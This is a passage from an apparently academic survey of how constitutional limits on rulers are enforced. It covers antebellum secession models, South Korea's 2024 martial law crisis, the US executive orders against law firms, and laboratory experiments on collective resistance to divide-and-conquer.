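Although unwritten, the limit was about as clear as a limit can be, because anyone could check it by counting. But Congress did not always keep to it. Free states outnumbered slave states for nine years after Ohio joined, and no crisis followed. Either the rule became firm only later, or Southerners were not yet worried enough to insist on it.

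The later crises were much more serious. Weingast argues that those of 1818 to 1820 and 1846 to 1850 were both about how to extend the balance between free and slave states to new territory, and that each ended in a compromise that preserved it. The second compromise fits his argument less well, since it admitted California as a free state without a matching slave state. In March 1850 John Calhoun, the leading defender of slavery in the Senate, complained that the equilibrium between North and South was already gone.

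Attempts in the 1850s to restore the balance between free and slave states failed. Immigration had made the North more populous, so a candidate could win the presidency without the South. The cotton boom had raised the price of slaves until, in Weingast's view, using them in the West was no longer profitable, which left few places where new slave states could form. Democratic leaders tried to admit Kansas as a slave state but failed.

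Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 promising to stop slavery from spreading but to leave it alone where it existed. Historians have asked why slaveholders found this so threatening. Weingast argues that without a veto in the Senate, the South had only Lincoln's word to rely on, and even if he kept it, he could not bind the next president.

Seven of the fifteen slave states seceded before Lincoln took office. Four more followed after Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter and Lincoln called for troops to put down the rebellion, and the other four stayed in the union. All fifteen had lost the same veto, so its loss cannot explain why they acted differently. Their differing stakes in slavery explain part of it, since the states that left first generally had the highest proportions of enslaved people. Virginia and the three states that seceded with it also faced a new choice in April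 1861, because staying in the union now meant helping to fight the states that had left.

*Constitution or Conflict?* (Grossman 2002) explains the same secession using a model with no Senate veto or coordination problem. Two parties disagree over a recurring issue. Under a constitution, they compete for power, and the winner may push policy only so far in its own favour. The loser can accept the result or fight.

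Suppose the issue is worth 10 a year to the South if it gets everything it wants and nothing if the North does. In a war the South would have an even chance of winning and would lose 3 a year from the fighting either way, so war is worth 10 × ½ − 3, or 2 a year. The constitution lets the winner of an election take 70 per cent of what it wants and leaves the loser 30 per cent. The South would therefore stay even if it expected to lose every election, because it would still get 3 a year.

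Now suppose that the price of slaves doubles and the issue is worth 20. Fighting is then worth 20 × ½ − 3, or 7 a year. If the South has just lost an election but expects to win half of future elections, staying is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.6 a year with a discount factor of 0.9, so it stays. If it expects to lose them all, staying is worth only 6 a year, so it fights. With these numbers, the higher stakes and the loss of electoral power together cause a war, but neither would alone.

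In Grossman's model, a constitution can settle a dispute only if neither side considers the dispute too important compared with the losses from fighting, and neither has too large an advantage in a war. The balance rule could be one way of limiting what a winner can take, so his model and Weingast's are partly compatible. But Weingast's account implies that keeping the peace in 1861 required a new guarantee for slaveholders, while Grossman's implies that peace could also have held if both sides had expected a terrible enough war.

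In both accounts, peace depended on satisfying slaveholders, and the arrangement that stabilized the constitution kept nearly four million people in slavery by 1860. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on the issue of slavery, and became so again, for white men, after the Compromise of 1877. That compromise settled a disputed presidential election, and the new president withdrew the last federal troops protecting Republican governments in the South.

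The disenfranchisement of Black Southerners is strong evidence that a clear constitutional limit is not enough to restrain rulers. The Fifteenth Amendment, in force since 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Southern states evaded it with poll taxes and literacy tests, and mobs used violence. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Almost everyone in the country must have known what was happening. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters, partly because it doubted it could enforce the order against a hostile white population. Most white Northerners had no reason to fear that they would lose the vote next, and they acquiesced for decades.

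### South Korea since December 2024

South Korea's constitution sets unusually precise limits on martial law. The president may declare it in a war or a comparable emergency, and must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly, the legislature, requests it. Under martial law, the constitution allows special measures affecting the government and the courts, but not the Assembly. On the night of 3 December 2024, with no war under way, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The military decree that followed banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

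Yoon seems to have understood that he would benefit if people couldn't tell whether an emergency was real. Prosecutors accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea. The Korea Times (2026) reports in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* that the Seoul High Court found he approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law. If North Korea had attacked, many South Koreans might have thought the emergency was real, and those who doubted it could not have been sure that others did too.

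Yoon also tried to preserve some appearance of legality. The High Court acquitted him of perjury in September 2026, finding that he had probably meant to hold a Cabinet meeting to meet the minimum requirements for martial law (*Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial*, The Korea Times, 2026). But the courts convicted him of denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate and of falsifying the proclamation to hide this.

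The legislators had to get at least 151 of the Assembly's 300 members into the chamber to vote to end martial law. Police had closed the gates, so some members climbed the fence. By about one in the morning, 190 had made it inside, and all of them voted to end it. Eighteen belonged to Yoon's own People Power Party. The opposition parties held 192 seats, enough to lift martial law without any votes from the president's party.

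Removing Yoon was different, because impeachment required 200 votes. On 7 December all but three of his party's 108 legislators refused to take part, and the motion failed. Over the next week there were large protests, and Yoon defended his actions on television. The second motion then passed with 204 votes, including at least twelve from his party. His party's legislators were the nearest thing to Weingast's beneficiaries. Most of them never turned against him, and those who did had already seen him fail.

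Citizens had less than three hours to coordinate. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, broadcast live on his way to the Assembly and asked people to join him there. Television stations were also showing the building, so viewers knew where to go and could see that others were already there. Thousands came. Some helped legislators over the fence, and others stood in front of military vehicles. Older Koreans also remembered Gwangju, where troops enforcing martial law in 1980 had killed well over a hundred civilians. That memory could have kept people at home as easily as it brought them out, but it meant that few needed the danger explained.

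A few thousand people, a tiny fraction of Seoul's population, mattered because they were at the building where the vote had to take place, and because soldiers could not clear it without hurting people on live television.

The soldiers had the means to stop the vote. Special forces landed by helicopter, broke windows and entered the building, while the Assembly's staff blocked corridors with furniture. But the troops did not fire on anyone or force their way into the chamber. Their commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out, which Yoon denied. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said martial law had ended quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

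There is little evidence that the soldiers coordinated this. Many did not know their mission until they arrived. Moving slowly is also a low-risk way to resist, because a superior cannot easily tell a reluctant soldier from a confused one. AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls the attempt poorly planned, and better planning might have given the soldiers less room to hesitate. So the case supports the claim that a ruler depends on people to carry out his orders, but gives much weaker support to the claim that those people refuse because they expect their comrades to refuse.

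Yoon could rely on a smaller group, his presidential guards, for longer. In early January 2025, after his impeachment, they stopped investigators from detaining him, but they put up little resistance when the investigators returned later that month. An appeal judge said Yoon had tried to use the guards as his own private force (The Korea Times, 2026). Hume's emperor could terrify his subjects with such a guard alone, but Yoon's guards faced police and courts that no longer obeyed him.

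In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. Judge Jee Kui-youn found that he had used soldiers and police to try to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and rule without checks for a considerable time. Appeal hearings began in April. In July, according to AP's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, the Supreme Court confirmed a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included using the guards to resist arrest. In the drone case, the High Court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) mentions the life sentence for insurrection but no appeal ruling on it.

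These sentences came after Yoon had lost power, so they did not stop him. They may deter the next president, although one who expected to succeed would not expect to be tried.

### The US executive orders against law firms

Yoon wronged the whole legislature in one night, whereas President Donald Trump targeted law firms individually, with separate executive orders in the spring of 2025. The orders revoked security clearances, restricted access to government buildings, directed agencies to end contracts with the firms or their clients, and required contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. A firm that depends on large corporate clients can lose them quickly under such an order, even if it eventually wins in court.

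The administration said the firms had discriminated in hiring and "weaponised" the legal system against Trump and his allies, the International Bar Association's *US presidency* reports. It has also cited national security. In court, the Justice Department argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech does not cover a firm's commercial associations, including which lawyers it hires, according to the Miami Herald. Conservative groups backed the government with a brief accusing one of the firms, Perkins Coie, of misconduct over its part in allegations that Trump had links to Russia.

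The firms said Trump was punishing them because of the people they had represented or employed. Perkins Coie had advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in that year's election. In its ruling for WilmerHale, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted Trump's statement, made after his 2024 victory, that there were a lot of firms "we're going to be going after."

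| Response | Firms |
|---|---|
| Received an order and sued | Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey |
| Received an order and settled | Paul Weiss |
| Settled without having received an order | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Skadden Arps, Willkie Farr, Milbank, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher, Cadwalader |

The nine firms that settled promised free legal work worth about $940 million in total. Uncertainty about the law does not fully explain why they settled, because a judge had temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie on 12 March 2025, eight days before Paul Weiss made its deal. Brad Karp, then the chairman of Paul Weiss, wrote to his colleagues that he had hoped the profession would support the firm, but other firms had instead tried to take its clients and lawyers. He thought the firm might not survive a long fight. Rival firms were therefore in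 much the same position as Weingast's merchants, except that they could profit from a targeted firm's trouble without the government paying them.

Critics call the orders a divide-and-conquer tactic. *Collective action, explained* (2026), by the American advocacy group Protect Democracy, argues that authoritarian leaders attack one institution at a time because that institution's competitors gain by not defending it, and that each surrender makes the next attack easier. It contrasts Hungarian news outlets, which did not defend a newspaper the government had targeted, with Polish judges, who resisted together when their government tried to purge the courts.

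The government denies that there was a campaign. If each order was a justified response to one firm's conduct, there was no transgression and the other firms had nothing to defend. The critics' reading better fits the settlements by firms that had received no order, since those firms evidently thought they could be next. But their fears do not prove what the White House intended. According to Above the Law, Steve Bannon, a Trump ally outside the government, said the aim was to put the firms out of business. The American Bar Association, the largest association of American lawyers, is suing to find out more.

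More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, although few of them were among the country's largest. More than 850 partners at large firms later backed the bar association's lawsuit, according to Law360's *American Bar Association v. Executive Office of the President et al*. Some of these partners signed as individuals when their firms would not. Signing exposes a partner to some awkwardness at work, but it may put all of a firm's clients at risk.

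Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* presents Perkins Coie as a first mover that encouraged Jenner & Block and WilmerHale to sue. It may well have encouraged them, but both firms had received orders of their own by the time they sued. Because they were victims defending themselves, their lawsuits show little about whether a beneficiary will take risks for someone else.

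Each firm that sued could also win without anyone else suing, and each did. In four separate cases, judges appointed by presidents of both parties ruled the orders unconstitutional. This is closer to Weingast's variation in which a challenge by either group stops the ruler than to his main game. The coordination problem remained, since the rulings worked only because officials obeyed them. But the government asked a higher court to restore the orders rather than ignore the judges.

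In March 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would drop its appeals, then reversed that decision a day later. The appeals court heard arguments in May, and the appeals were still pending in August, according to Law & Crime's *White House lawyer tells judge American Bar Association can't discover* (2026). Judge Amir Ali ruled in March that the American Bar Association, in its own case, had plausibly alleged a realistic threat of sanctions. By August the White House was refusing to tell him who had drafted the orders, arguing that the drafters' names are part of the president's confidential deliberations.

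The firms that settled have had mixed results. Masnick (2026), a fierce critic of the firms, reports in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* the legal commentator David Lat's view that things had not turned out too badly for them. Then in July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine, and the four that had sued, for their communications about the deals. Some of the nine reportedly feared that if they objected, they would receive an executive order after all. A demand for documents is far milder than the original orders, and the firms that resisted got one too. Still, a firm that had settled to be left alone now had reason to raise its estimate of the chance of being wronged later. In the earlier extension of Weingast's model, that estimate determined whether the bribe was worth taking.

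The administration may also have gained an advantage that the courts could not undo, because they could restore four firms' access to government buildings but could not make a frightened firm take a case. Lat has reported that the largest firms are mostly absent from lawsuits challenging its policies. Smaller firms, which have less to lose, have taken on a large share of that work, as Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* describes.

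### Analytic narratives and their critics

As with the two Hungarian governments, Weingast's model would also have fitted the opposite outcomes. If the Whigs and Tories had stayed divided in 1688, the model would have explained that as a successful case of divide and conquer. Grossman's model fits secession about as well as Weingast's, so secession gives little reason to prefer either.

Ordeshook counted the Civil War as a success for the Constitution. Weingast's 2002 manuscript treats it as the breakdown of a stable constitution, but *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast 2010) describes it as a crisis caused by two incompatible visions of the union, not as a constitutional failure as such. A theory of why constitutions fail is hard to test if its supporters can decide afterwards whether a constitution failed.

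The cases are not a representative sample. Weingast chose England and the antebellum United States because they seemed to illustrate his argument, and South Korea and the law firms attract attention because they involved open confrontation. A president who considers declaring martial law and decides against it rarely becomes a case study. Cases in which a ruler weakens a limit so gradually that no one resists are also easy to miss, and they may be more common.

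Weingast's chapter on the balance rule appeared in *Analytic Narratives* (1998), a book in which he, Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal used game theory to explain particular historical episodes. The philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster attacked the book in "Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition" (2000). Elster thought the contributors often assumed, without enough evidence, that people had the beliefs and aims a model required. He also objected that they treated large groups as single people and neglected motives other than rational self-interest.

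These are serious objections to the account of secession. "The South" was fifteen states that made three different choices, and many secessionists spoke as much about honour as about property. To answer Elster, Weingast needs evidence that politicians valued the balance for the reason he gives. Calhoun's complaint about the lost equilibrium is some evidence, but he was more preoccupied with the subject than most.

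The five replied in *The Analytic Narrative Project* (2000) that they were trying to explain particular events and did not claim to have found general laws of history. They argued that formal models make an explanation's assumptions explicit, so that critics can check them against the historical record. They added that models also have implications that historians can look for, and that a model has to be changed if the evidence does not fit it.

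This is a good defence of using models in history, though it does not fully answer Elster. Adjusting a model until it fits one case teaches us something about the case, but the fit no longer tests the model. The defence is most convincing where the evidence concerns something the model was not built to explain. For self-enforcing constitutions, the most useful records are those made before the outcome was known, such as Halifax's warning to the Dissenters or the letter to William. They show that some people worried about being the next target or about rising alone, though Halifax and the letter's writers were trying to persuade their readers.

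Comparisons within a case can also help. Ruling-party legislators in Seoul had to decide twice in one week whether to impeach President Yoon, and some of them changed their votes. Their principles and the constitution's text can hardly have changed in that time, so neither explains the switch well. Several other things did change, including the size of the protests, Yoon's speech and his chances of surviving, but we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

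## Laboratory experiments on joint resistance

When some legislators in Yoon's party changed their votes within a week, too much else had changed for anyone to be sure why. In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as whether people can message each other or whether a ruler can see who resisted him. The participants play for real money, so whoever plays the ruler gives up some pay by respecting the limits.

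Cason and Mui have run most of the experiments on Weingast's game. Their main study, published in 2014, involved 378 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. The students played the game repeatedly in 42 sessions, with the payoffs in the table of farmers and merchants. Each session had nine participants in groups of three, with one ruler and two responders, who could challenge or acquiesce. Participants kept the same role throughout.

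The instructions did not mention politics. "Person 1" picked one of four "earnings squares", and Persons 2 and 3 then each chose X or Y. After each period, participants saw the choices and earnings of everyone in their group. Participants at Purdue typically received between $25 and $40.

Cason and Mui varied how long a group stayed together. Some groups lasted all 50 periods, and others exactly eight. In a third treatment, the experimenter threw an eight-sided die after each period and broke up the groups when it came up 8, so nobody knew which period would be the last. Cason and Mui compared these groups with another 144 students from an earlier experiment of theirs, who changed groups after every period, so that each period was close to a one-time encounter.

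### What repetition achieved

Nearly half of all rulers' attempts to wrong both responders came in the first ten periods, and the responders defeated 69 per cent of these. Rulers soon learned to avoid such attempts, and after the tenth period 95.5 per cent of transgressions were divide and conquer. The model predicts this pattern when the players meet only once, where responders who are ready to resist an attack on both of them can still be divided.

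Joint resistance to divide and conquer was much rarer. The table gives the share of periods in which rulers transgressed and the share of divide-and-conquer transgressions that both responders challenged. It leaves out the first 20 periods, when people were still learning the game. In the columns headed "with messages", the responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist.

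| How long groups lasted | Transgression, no messages | Transgression, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight periods | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die showed 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty periods | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition alone reduced transgressions less than Weingast's trigger strategies would allow. A 7/8 chance of another period gives players the same reason to care about the future as a discount factor of 7/8, far above the 1/4 that the strategies require, so permanent restraint was an equilibrium in the groups that the die broke up. Yet without messages, rulers in those groups transgressed almost as often as rulers who met new people every period, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Rulers transgressed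 clearly less often only in the groups that stayed together for 50 periods, and even there they did so two-thirds of the time.

The averages obscure large differences between sessions. In the die treatment without messages, rulers transgressed 40 per cent of the time in one session and at least 93 per cent of the time in each of the other five, under identical rules and payoffs. This is roughly what would happen if the game had several equilibria and different groups settled into different ones, though with only six sessions the difference could also reflect who happened to take part.

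The rulers who kept transgressing were acting sensibly. A ruler who tries to divide the responders gets 8 if he succeeds and nothing if both resist, compared with 6 for respecting the limits. Considering only the current period, trying to divide them earns him more on average as long as they resist together less than a quarter of the time. Joint resistance averaged at most 14 per cent in the table's treatments without messages.

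Some beneficiaries resisted even in the groups that lasted one period, where resisting could only lose them money. Cason and Mui attribute this to social preferences, meaning that people care about what happens to others as well as their own pay. Some participants seem to have disliked the ruler's behaviour enough to pay to stop it. For such a beneficiary, a transgression against somebody else becomes a stag hunt, because she wants to resist if she thinks the victim will too. It is harder to explain why repetition did not help people like her more.

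### Punishing a beneficiary who resists

Cason and Mui's explanation is that repetition also lets the ruler retaliate. In Weingast's trigger strategies, the ruler takes from both groups after one of them has failed to resist. But he could equally plan to take from any group that does resist. Suppose he has been taking from the farmers and paying the merchants, and the merchants join a challenge. In the next period, he takes from the merchants and offers the bribe to the farmers. The merchants have shown that they will resist even when paid, but he does not yet know whether the farmers would.

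If the farmers take the money, the merchants have given up a comfortable position and become permanent victims. If the farmers refuse it and resist too, the ruler has nobody left to bribe and backs down.

A short calculation shows how much confidence this requires of a beneficiary. Suppose she would pay *v* in each period to see the ruler stopped, the game continues with probability 7/8, and the current victim will certainly challenge. If she resists, the ruler targets her next, and the former victim helps her with probability *p*. Taking the bribe for as long as the game lasts is worth 72 to her on average, while resisting is worth 20.1 + *v* + *p*(42 + 7*v*). If she is certain of the former victim's help, she will resist when *v* is about 1.2 or more. If she thinks the chances are even, *v* has to be nearly 7, which is most of the 8 she would earn under a ruler who respected the limits.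 A person with quite strong principles could therefore take the bribe because she doubts that the victim is principled enough to help her later.

The rulers in the laboratory behaved much as this theory predicts. Cason and Mui looked at eight-period games in which the ruler transgressed in at least six periods. In nine of these games, the ruler began with divide and conquer and only the beneficiary challenged him. He made that beneficiary his next victim in eight of the nine. In another 13 games, both responders challenged the first transgression, and the ruler targeted the beneficiary next in ten of them.

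The first set of cases is small but more telling than the second. A defeated ruler might switch targets simply because his last attempt failed. In the first set, only the beneficiary had challenged the ruler, which is not enough to defeat him. These rulers changed victims even after collecting their full 8.

Cason and Mui selected these games because transgression had persisted in them, which leaves out the cases where resistance worked. Across all the treatments with repetition, a challenge by the beneficiary more than doubled both the odds that the ruler would switch victims and the odds that he would stop transgressing. A challenge by the victim had no clear effect on either. Of the 30 eight-period games in which the ruler tried divide and conquer at least once but ended up respecting the limits, 26 included resistance by a beneficiary. Resistance is therefore risky for a beneficiary,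 who may end the transgressions or become the next victim.

This also explains why resistance faded within each game. With messages, the two responders jointly challenged 33 per cent of divide-and-conquer transgressions in the first three periods of a die-ended group and 16 per cent after that. Groups that resisted successfully at the start often had nothing more to resist, while the others gave up. Under Weingast's trigger strategies there would have been no transgressions, so the participants were doing something different, closer to testing each other.

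To test whether fear of retaliation kept beneficiaries from resisting, Cason and Mui hid their identities from the ruler. In six sessions with eight-period groups and no messages, the computer reshuffled the labels "Person 2" and "Person 3" every period. The ruler still faced the same two people but could not tell which had resisted him. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent when the ruler could identify them, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

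Cason and Mui conclude that the threat of punishment had been deterring resistance. That is probably right, but the reshuffling also prevented the ruler from repeatedly favouring the same responder, because he could not tell them apart. If he goes on taking from one of them every period, each is the victim about half the time and averages 5.5, well below the 8 that restraint would give them. Even a completely selfish beneficiary then has a reason to resist, since she is quite likely to be the next victim. The treatment cannot separate this motive from a reduced fear of punishment, but under both explanations a ruler gains a lot from knowing who supports him.

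### Messages between responders

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that rulers transgressed less when responders could send messages. If people cared only about their own pay, messages should not have helped in a single meeting. Rulers refrained from transgressing in 7 per cent of periods without communication and in 25 to 37 per cent with it, depending on whether responders sent messages before or after the ruler chose. In a 2010 working paper, Rigdon and Smith replicated the finding that messages reduce transgression. Cason and Mui also report that their additional treatments gave further evidence of social preferences.

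In the 2014 study too, messages made a difference under every form of repetition, though the fall in transgression was only marginally significant for the eight-period groups. Their effect was particularly strong when people knew they would be together for a long time. In the first period of the 50-period groups, joint resistance to divide and conquer was 25 per cent without messages and 81 per cent with them.

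After the ruler had chosen, each responder sent the other an X or a Y to show what she intended to do, but she was free to do otherwise. The next table combines the results from all four treatments with messages.

| Who signalled an intention to resist | Transgressions | Both then resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
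| Both | 571 | 59% |

In nearly half of these cases, the victim signalled resistance and the beneficiary did not, and joint resistance almost never followed. The beneficiary's answer mattered most because everybody already knew that the victim had a reason to resist, whereas the beneficiary was being paid to stay out of it. Offering help also carried little risk, since the ruler could not see the message. Without messages, a beneficiary could show her intentions only by resisting, which exposed her to retaliation.

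Messages also made futile resistance by victims less common. With messages, only one of the two responders challenged in 22 to 29 per cent of divide-and-conquer transgressions, down from 28 to 42 per cent without them. When messages were available, responders relied on them more than on what the other responder had done in earlier periods.

These results are good evidence for the coordination theory, because the messages changed what each responder expected of the other and resistance rose, while the payoffs and the responders' power to stop the ruler stayed the same. But the effect depended on a minority of beneficiaries who were willing to lose money. Beneficiaries signalled an intention to resist in only about a third of cases. If none had been willing, the messages could not have helped responders coordinate.

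The benefit also depends on privacy. In the 2007 experiment, rulers who could read the messages used them to decide whom to target, and responders wrote differently when they knew the ruler was reading. Cason and Mui infer that rulers have a reason to make their subjects' conversations observable. They cite the Chinese government's then-new requirement that microblog users register under their real names.

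Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, found that joint resistance rose from 15 per cent with restricted messages to 58 per cent when responders could write whatever they liked. Writing freely mattered more than having several chances to exchange intentions. If responders jointly resisted 58 per cent of the time, a ruler who divided them would average about 3.4 with the payoffs used here, compared with 6 for leaving them alone.

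It is less clear what the extra words did. They may have let people argue about fairness or make promises they felt bound to keep. The economists Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser suggest that ordinary language, unlike an X or a Y, also conveys how strongly the sender wants her message followed.

Free conversation also helps in a related game without a ruler. In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016) had participants divide their resources between producing wealth and stealing it from each other. When they could exchange free-form messages, most participants put far less into theft and most groups wasted much less. The benefit of conversation is therefore less likely to be specific to Cason and Mui's game, although persuading people not to steal is easier than persuading them to take a risk for somebody else.

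### Does the threat of overthrow restrain elites?

Weingast's theory also needs rulers to respond to the prospect of resistance. Many historians and economists assume that they do. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for example, argue that Britain's elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to head off a revolution. Historical records can seldom confirm such a motive.

Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020), in *Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?*, tested the idea on students in Bonn. They put the students in groups of six and gave each student a rank by lottery. In every period the six met in pairs. If one player claimed a prize and the other conceded it, the claimer got 10 tokens and the other got 1. If both claimed or both conceded, neither got anything. Players saw an on-screen recommendation that the higher-ranked player claim, but only the players'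 own choices enforced this.

In some groups, players who had earned tokens could give a share of them to the person they had just met. In some, players could also overthrow the ranking. If all three pairs failed to agree in the same period, a new lottery assigned the ranks. An overthrow took persistence, because two high-ranked players met in 60 per cent of periods and could prevent it by following the recommendation.

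The groups that could not overthrow anything show how much a rule's acceptance depends on what people get from it. Over 50 periods, all three pairs failed to agree in 8.8 periods on average when nobody could share their winnings, and in 1.6 when they could, although the recommendation was equally clear in both cases. These results fit well with Hardin's view that a constitution lasts if the people who could wreck it do better under it. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues also cite Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, who found that focal points lose much of their power once the players' payoffs differ even slightly.

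The threat of overthrow did not make the elites more generous. High earners gave away an average of 2.0 tokens per period when their rank was secure and 2.1 when it was not. Players overthrew the ranking in 14 of the 15 groups that could both share winnings and overthrow it. In those groups, the players who had started at the top earned 3.6 tokens per period, one token less than top players whose rank was secure, and those who had started at the bottom did not clearly gain.

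Six of the 15 groups had no overthrows in the second half of the experiment. The top-ranked players in these groups gave more than those in the other nine (2.5 tokens compared with 1.4) and also earned more (5.0 compared with 3.3). They had already been more generous in the first half, many of them before they had a high rank, which suggests that they had not learned generosity from the fate of their predecessors. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues conclude that the overthrows worked by selection, removing stingy elites until the lottery happened to install generous ones.

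They describe the elites who fell as short-sighted, but a prisoner's dilemma within the elite could also explain their fall. Three people shared the top half of the ranking, and each decided alone how much to give. A player who gave generously made things more stable for the other two as well, while one who gave little could provoke the lower ranks however much the others gave. Weingast's ruler does not face this dilemma because he is a single player.

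No one defined how much generosity was enough, either. A player at the bottom could expect 5.5 tokens as an average member of the group, provided everyone followed the ranking. To match that, the winner of each prize would have had to give away 4.5 of the 10 tokens. The lower ranks accepted less because an overthrow was slow and expensive, but elites had to guess how much less. In Cason and Mui's game, the ruler knows exactly which choice is safe, and after early defeats rulers mostly stopped wronging both responders. A constitution that specified what the elite owed might have made the threat of overthrow more effective in Bonn, but the experiment did not include one.

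### When the players disagree about politics

In politics, it matters that people often like the ruler or dislike his victims, but the neutral wording of these experiments removes such feelings. Cason and colleagues (2025), in *Ideological polarization and collective resistance*, registered a trial in July 2025 to bring them back. They planned to ask Americans for their views on immigration, discrimination against women, discrimination against LGBTQ people, climate change and inequality. They would then form 300 groups of three people who considered the same issue the most important, and each group would play Weingast's game once.

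In half of the groups, the two citizens agree on the issue and the ruler holds the opposite view. In the other half, the ruler agrees with one citizen against the other. Only half of the groups of each kind learn who agrees with whom. The uninformed groups have the same mix of opinions as the informed ones, so comparing them isolates the effect of this knowledge.

The registry lists the trial as still in development, and no results appear to have been published by December 2026. If the theory so far is right, beneficiaries should be least willing to resist when they know they agree with the ruler and disagree with the victim, because they would care less about the victim and have less reason to expect the victim's help later.

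The nearest available experiment concerns obedience rather than resistance. According to IZA, a German institute for labour economics, Christoph Feldhaus, Lukas Reinhardt and Matthias Sutter recruited 1,300 supporters and opponents of Donald Trump. Someone who either shared or opposed each participant's view of Trump restricted one of the participant's choices, such as how to split a sum of money. The researchers concluded that polarization makes people less willing to follow rules. People may also judge a ruler's breach of a legal limit by who the ruler is, but this experiment did not test that.

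### From three players to a country

Weingast's groups are farmers and merchants, while most of the laboratory players were individual students. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replaced each player with a group that decided together. They found the same rates of resistance and of divide and conquer as among individuals, even though groups often behave more selfishly in experiments, which might have reduced resistance. Messages again helped to deter rulers.

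This supports treating an organised body, such as a union or a party committee, as one player. It cannot be used to predict how a crowd will behave, because members of a group that makes a single decision cannot stay at home while the others march, as people in a crowd can.

The choice of students matters less than it may seem, because researchers have run similar games with other people, including Chinese villagers in *Collective Resistance Under Authoritarianism*, where the masses could win a larger share only by protesting unanimously. The small stakes are a more serious limitation. A failed challenge cost Cason and Mui's responders only a fraction of one period's earnings, whereas people who resist a real ruler may go to prison. Had the responders risked more, more beneficiaries would presumably have taken the bribe. On the other hand, people in real confrontations may feel an anger or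 loyalty that choosing between X and Y does not arouse. Neither 27 nor 58 per cent is therefore a sound estimate of how often citizens will resist. The direction of the effects is more likely to hold outside the laboratory, particularly for private messages, whose effect appeared under several arrangements.

Laboratory players also know far more than citizens do. They can see the payoff table, so they always know whether the ruler has wronged somebody and that he would gain as much from wronging one responder as the other. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models a bystander who doesn't know whether the ruler would gain as much from attacking her as from attacking someone else. When he attacks someone else, she cannot tell whether he has a particular quarrel with that victim or is beginning a campaign that will reach her.

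Suppose that the ruler's gain from conquering each of two victims could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and that everyone knows which victim he wants more. He attacks that one first, at a cost of *c*. If the bystander expects the first victim to surrender, the chance that she is next is

(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

This is 2/3 when *c* is 0.2 and 1/3 when *c* is 0.5. If she would lose 10 from conquest and an average of 5 from joining the defence, she will join only if she puts her own risk above ½. She would therefore help after an attack when *c* is 0.2 but might stay out when *c* is 0.5.

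Breaking the rules can damage a ruler's reputation, but a shocking violation may look so exceptional that bystanders assume the ruler had some special reason for it. This could offset the greater resistance that flagrant breaches are expected to meet compared with ambiguous ones. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people are more uncertain about the rules or about the ruler's intentions, and the existing experiments remove both kinds of uncertainty.

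For the same reason, these experiments do not test what a constitution adds in Weingast's account. None of Cason and Mui's treatments compared a clear written limit with a vague one. Researchers could test this by giving responders slightly different information about whether a transgression has occurred, and then showing some groups a shared rule for deciding. For now, the laboratory evidence that expectations matter is considerably better than the evidence that legal wording can set them.

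The rules of these games also guarantee that resistance works if enough people join it. When both of Cason and Mui's responders challenged the ruler, he always lost everything. He could not hire guards or find a third group to replace the two that had turned against him. A participant deciding whether to resist had to worry about whether the other responder would join and about retaliation, but not about whether the two together would be strong enough.

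## Surveys and cross-national data on whether limits are defended

Cason and Mui's students had no reason to prefer one ruler to another, but voters usually do, and when an elected government breaks the rules, its own supporters often benefit. In Weingast's model, limits on the ruler hold only if some of these beneficiaries turn against him. Surveys can show how many would, in far larger samples than a laboratory can hold, although respondents risk nothing by choosing an answer on a screen.

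### Voters and their own party

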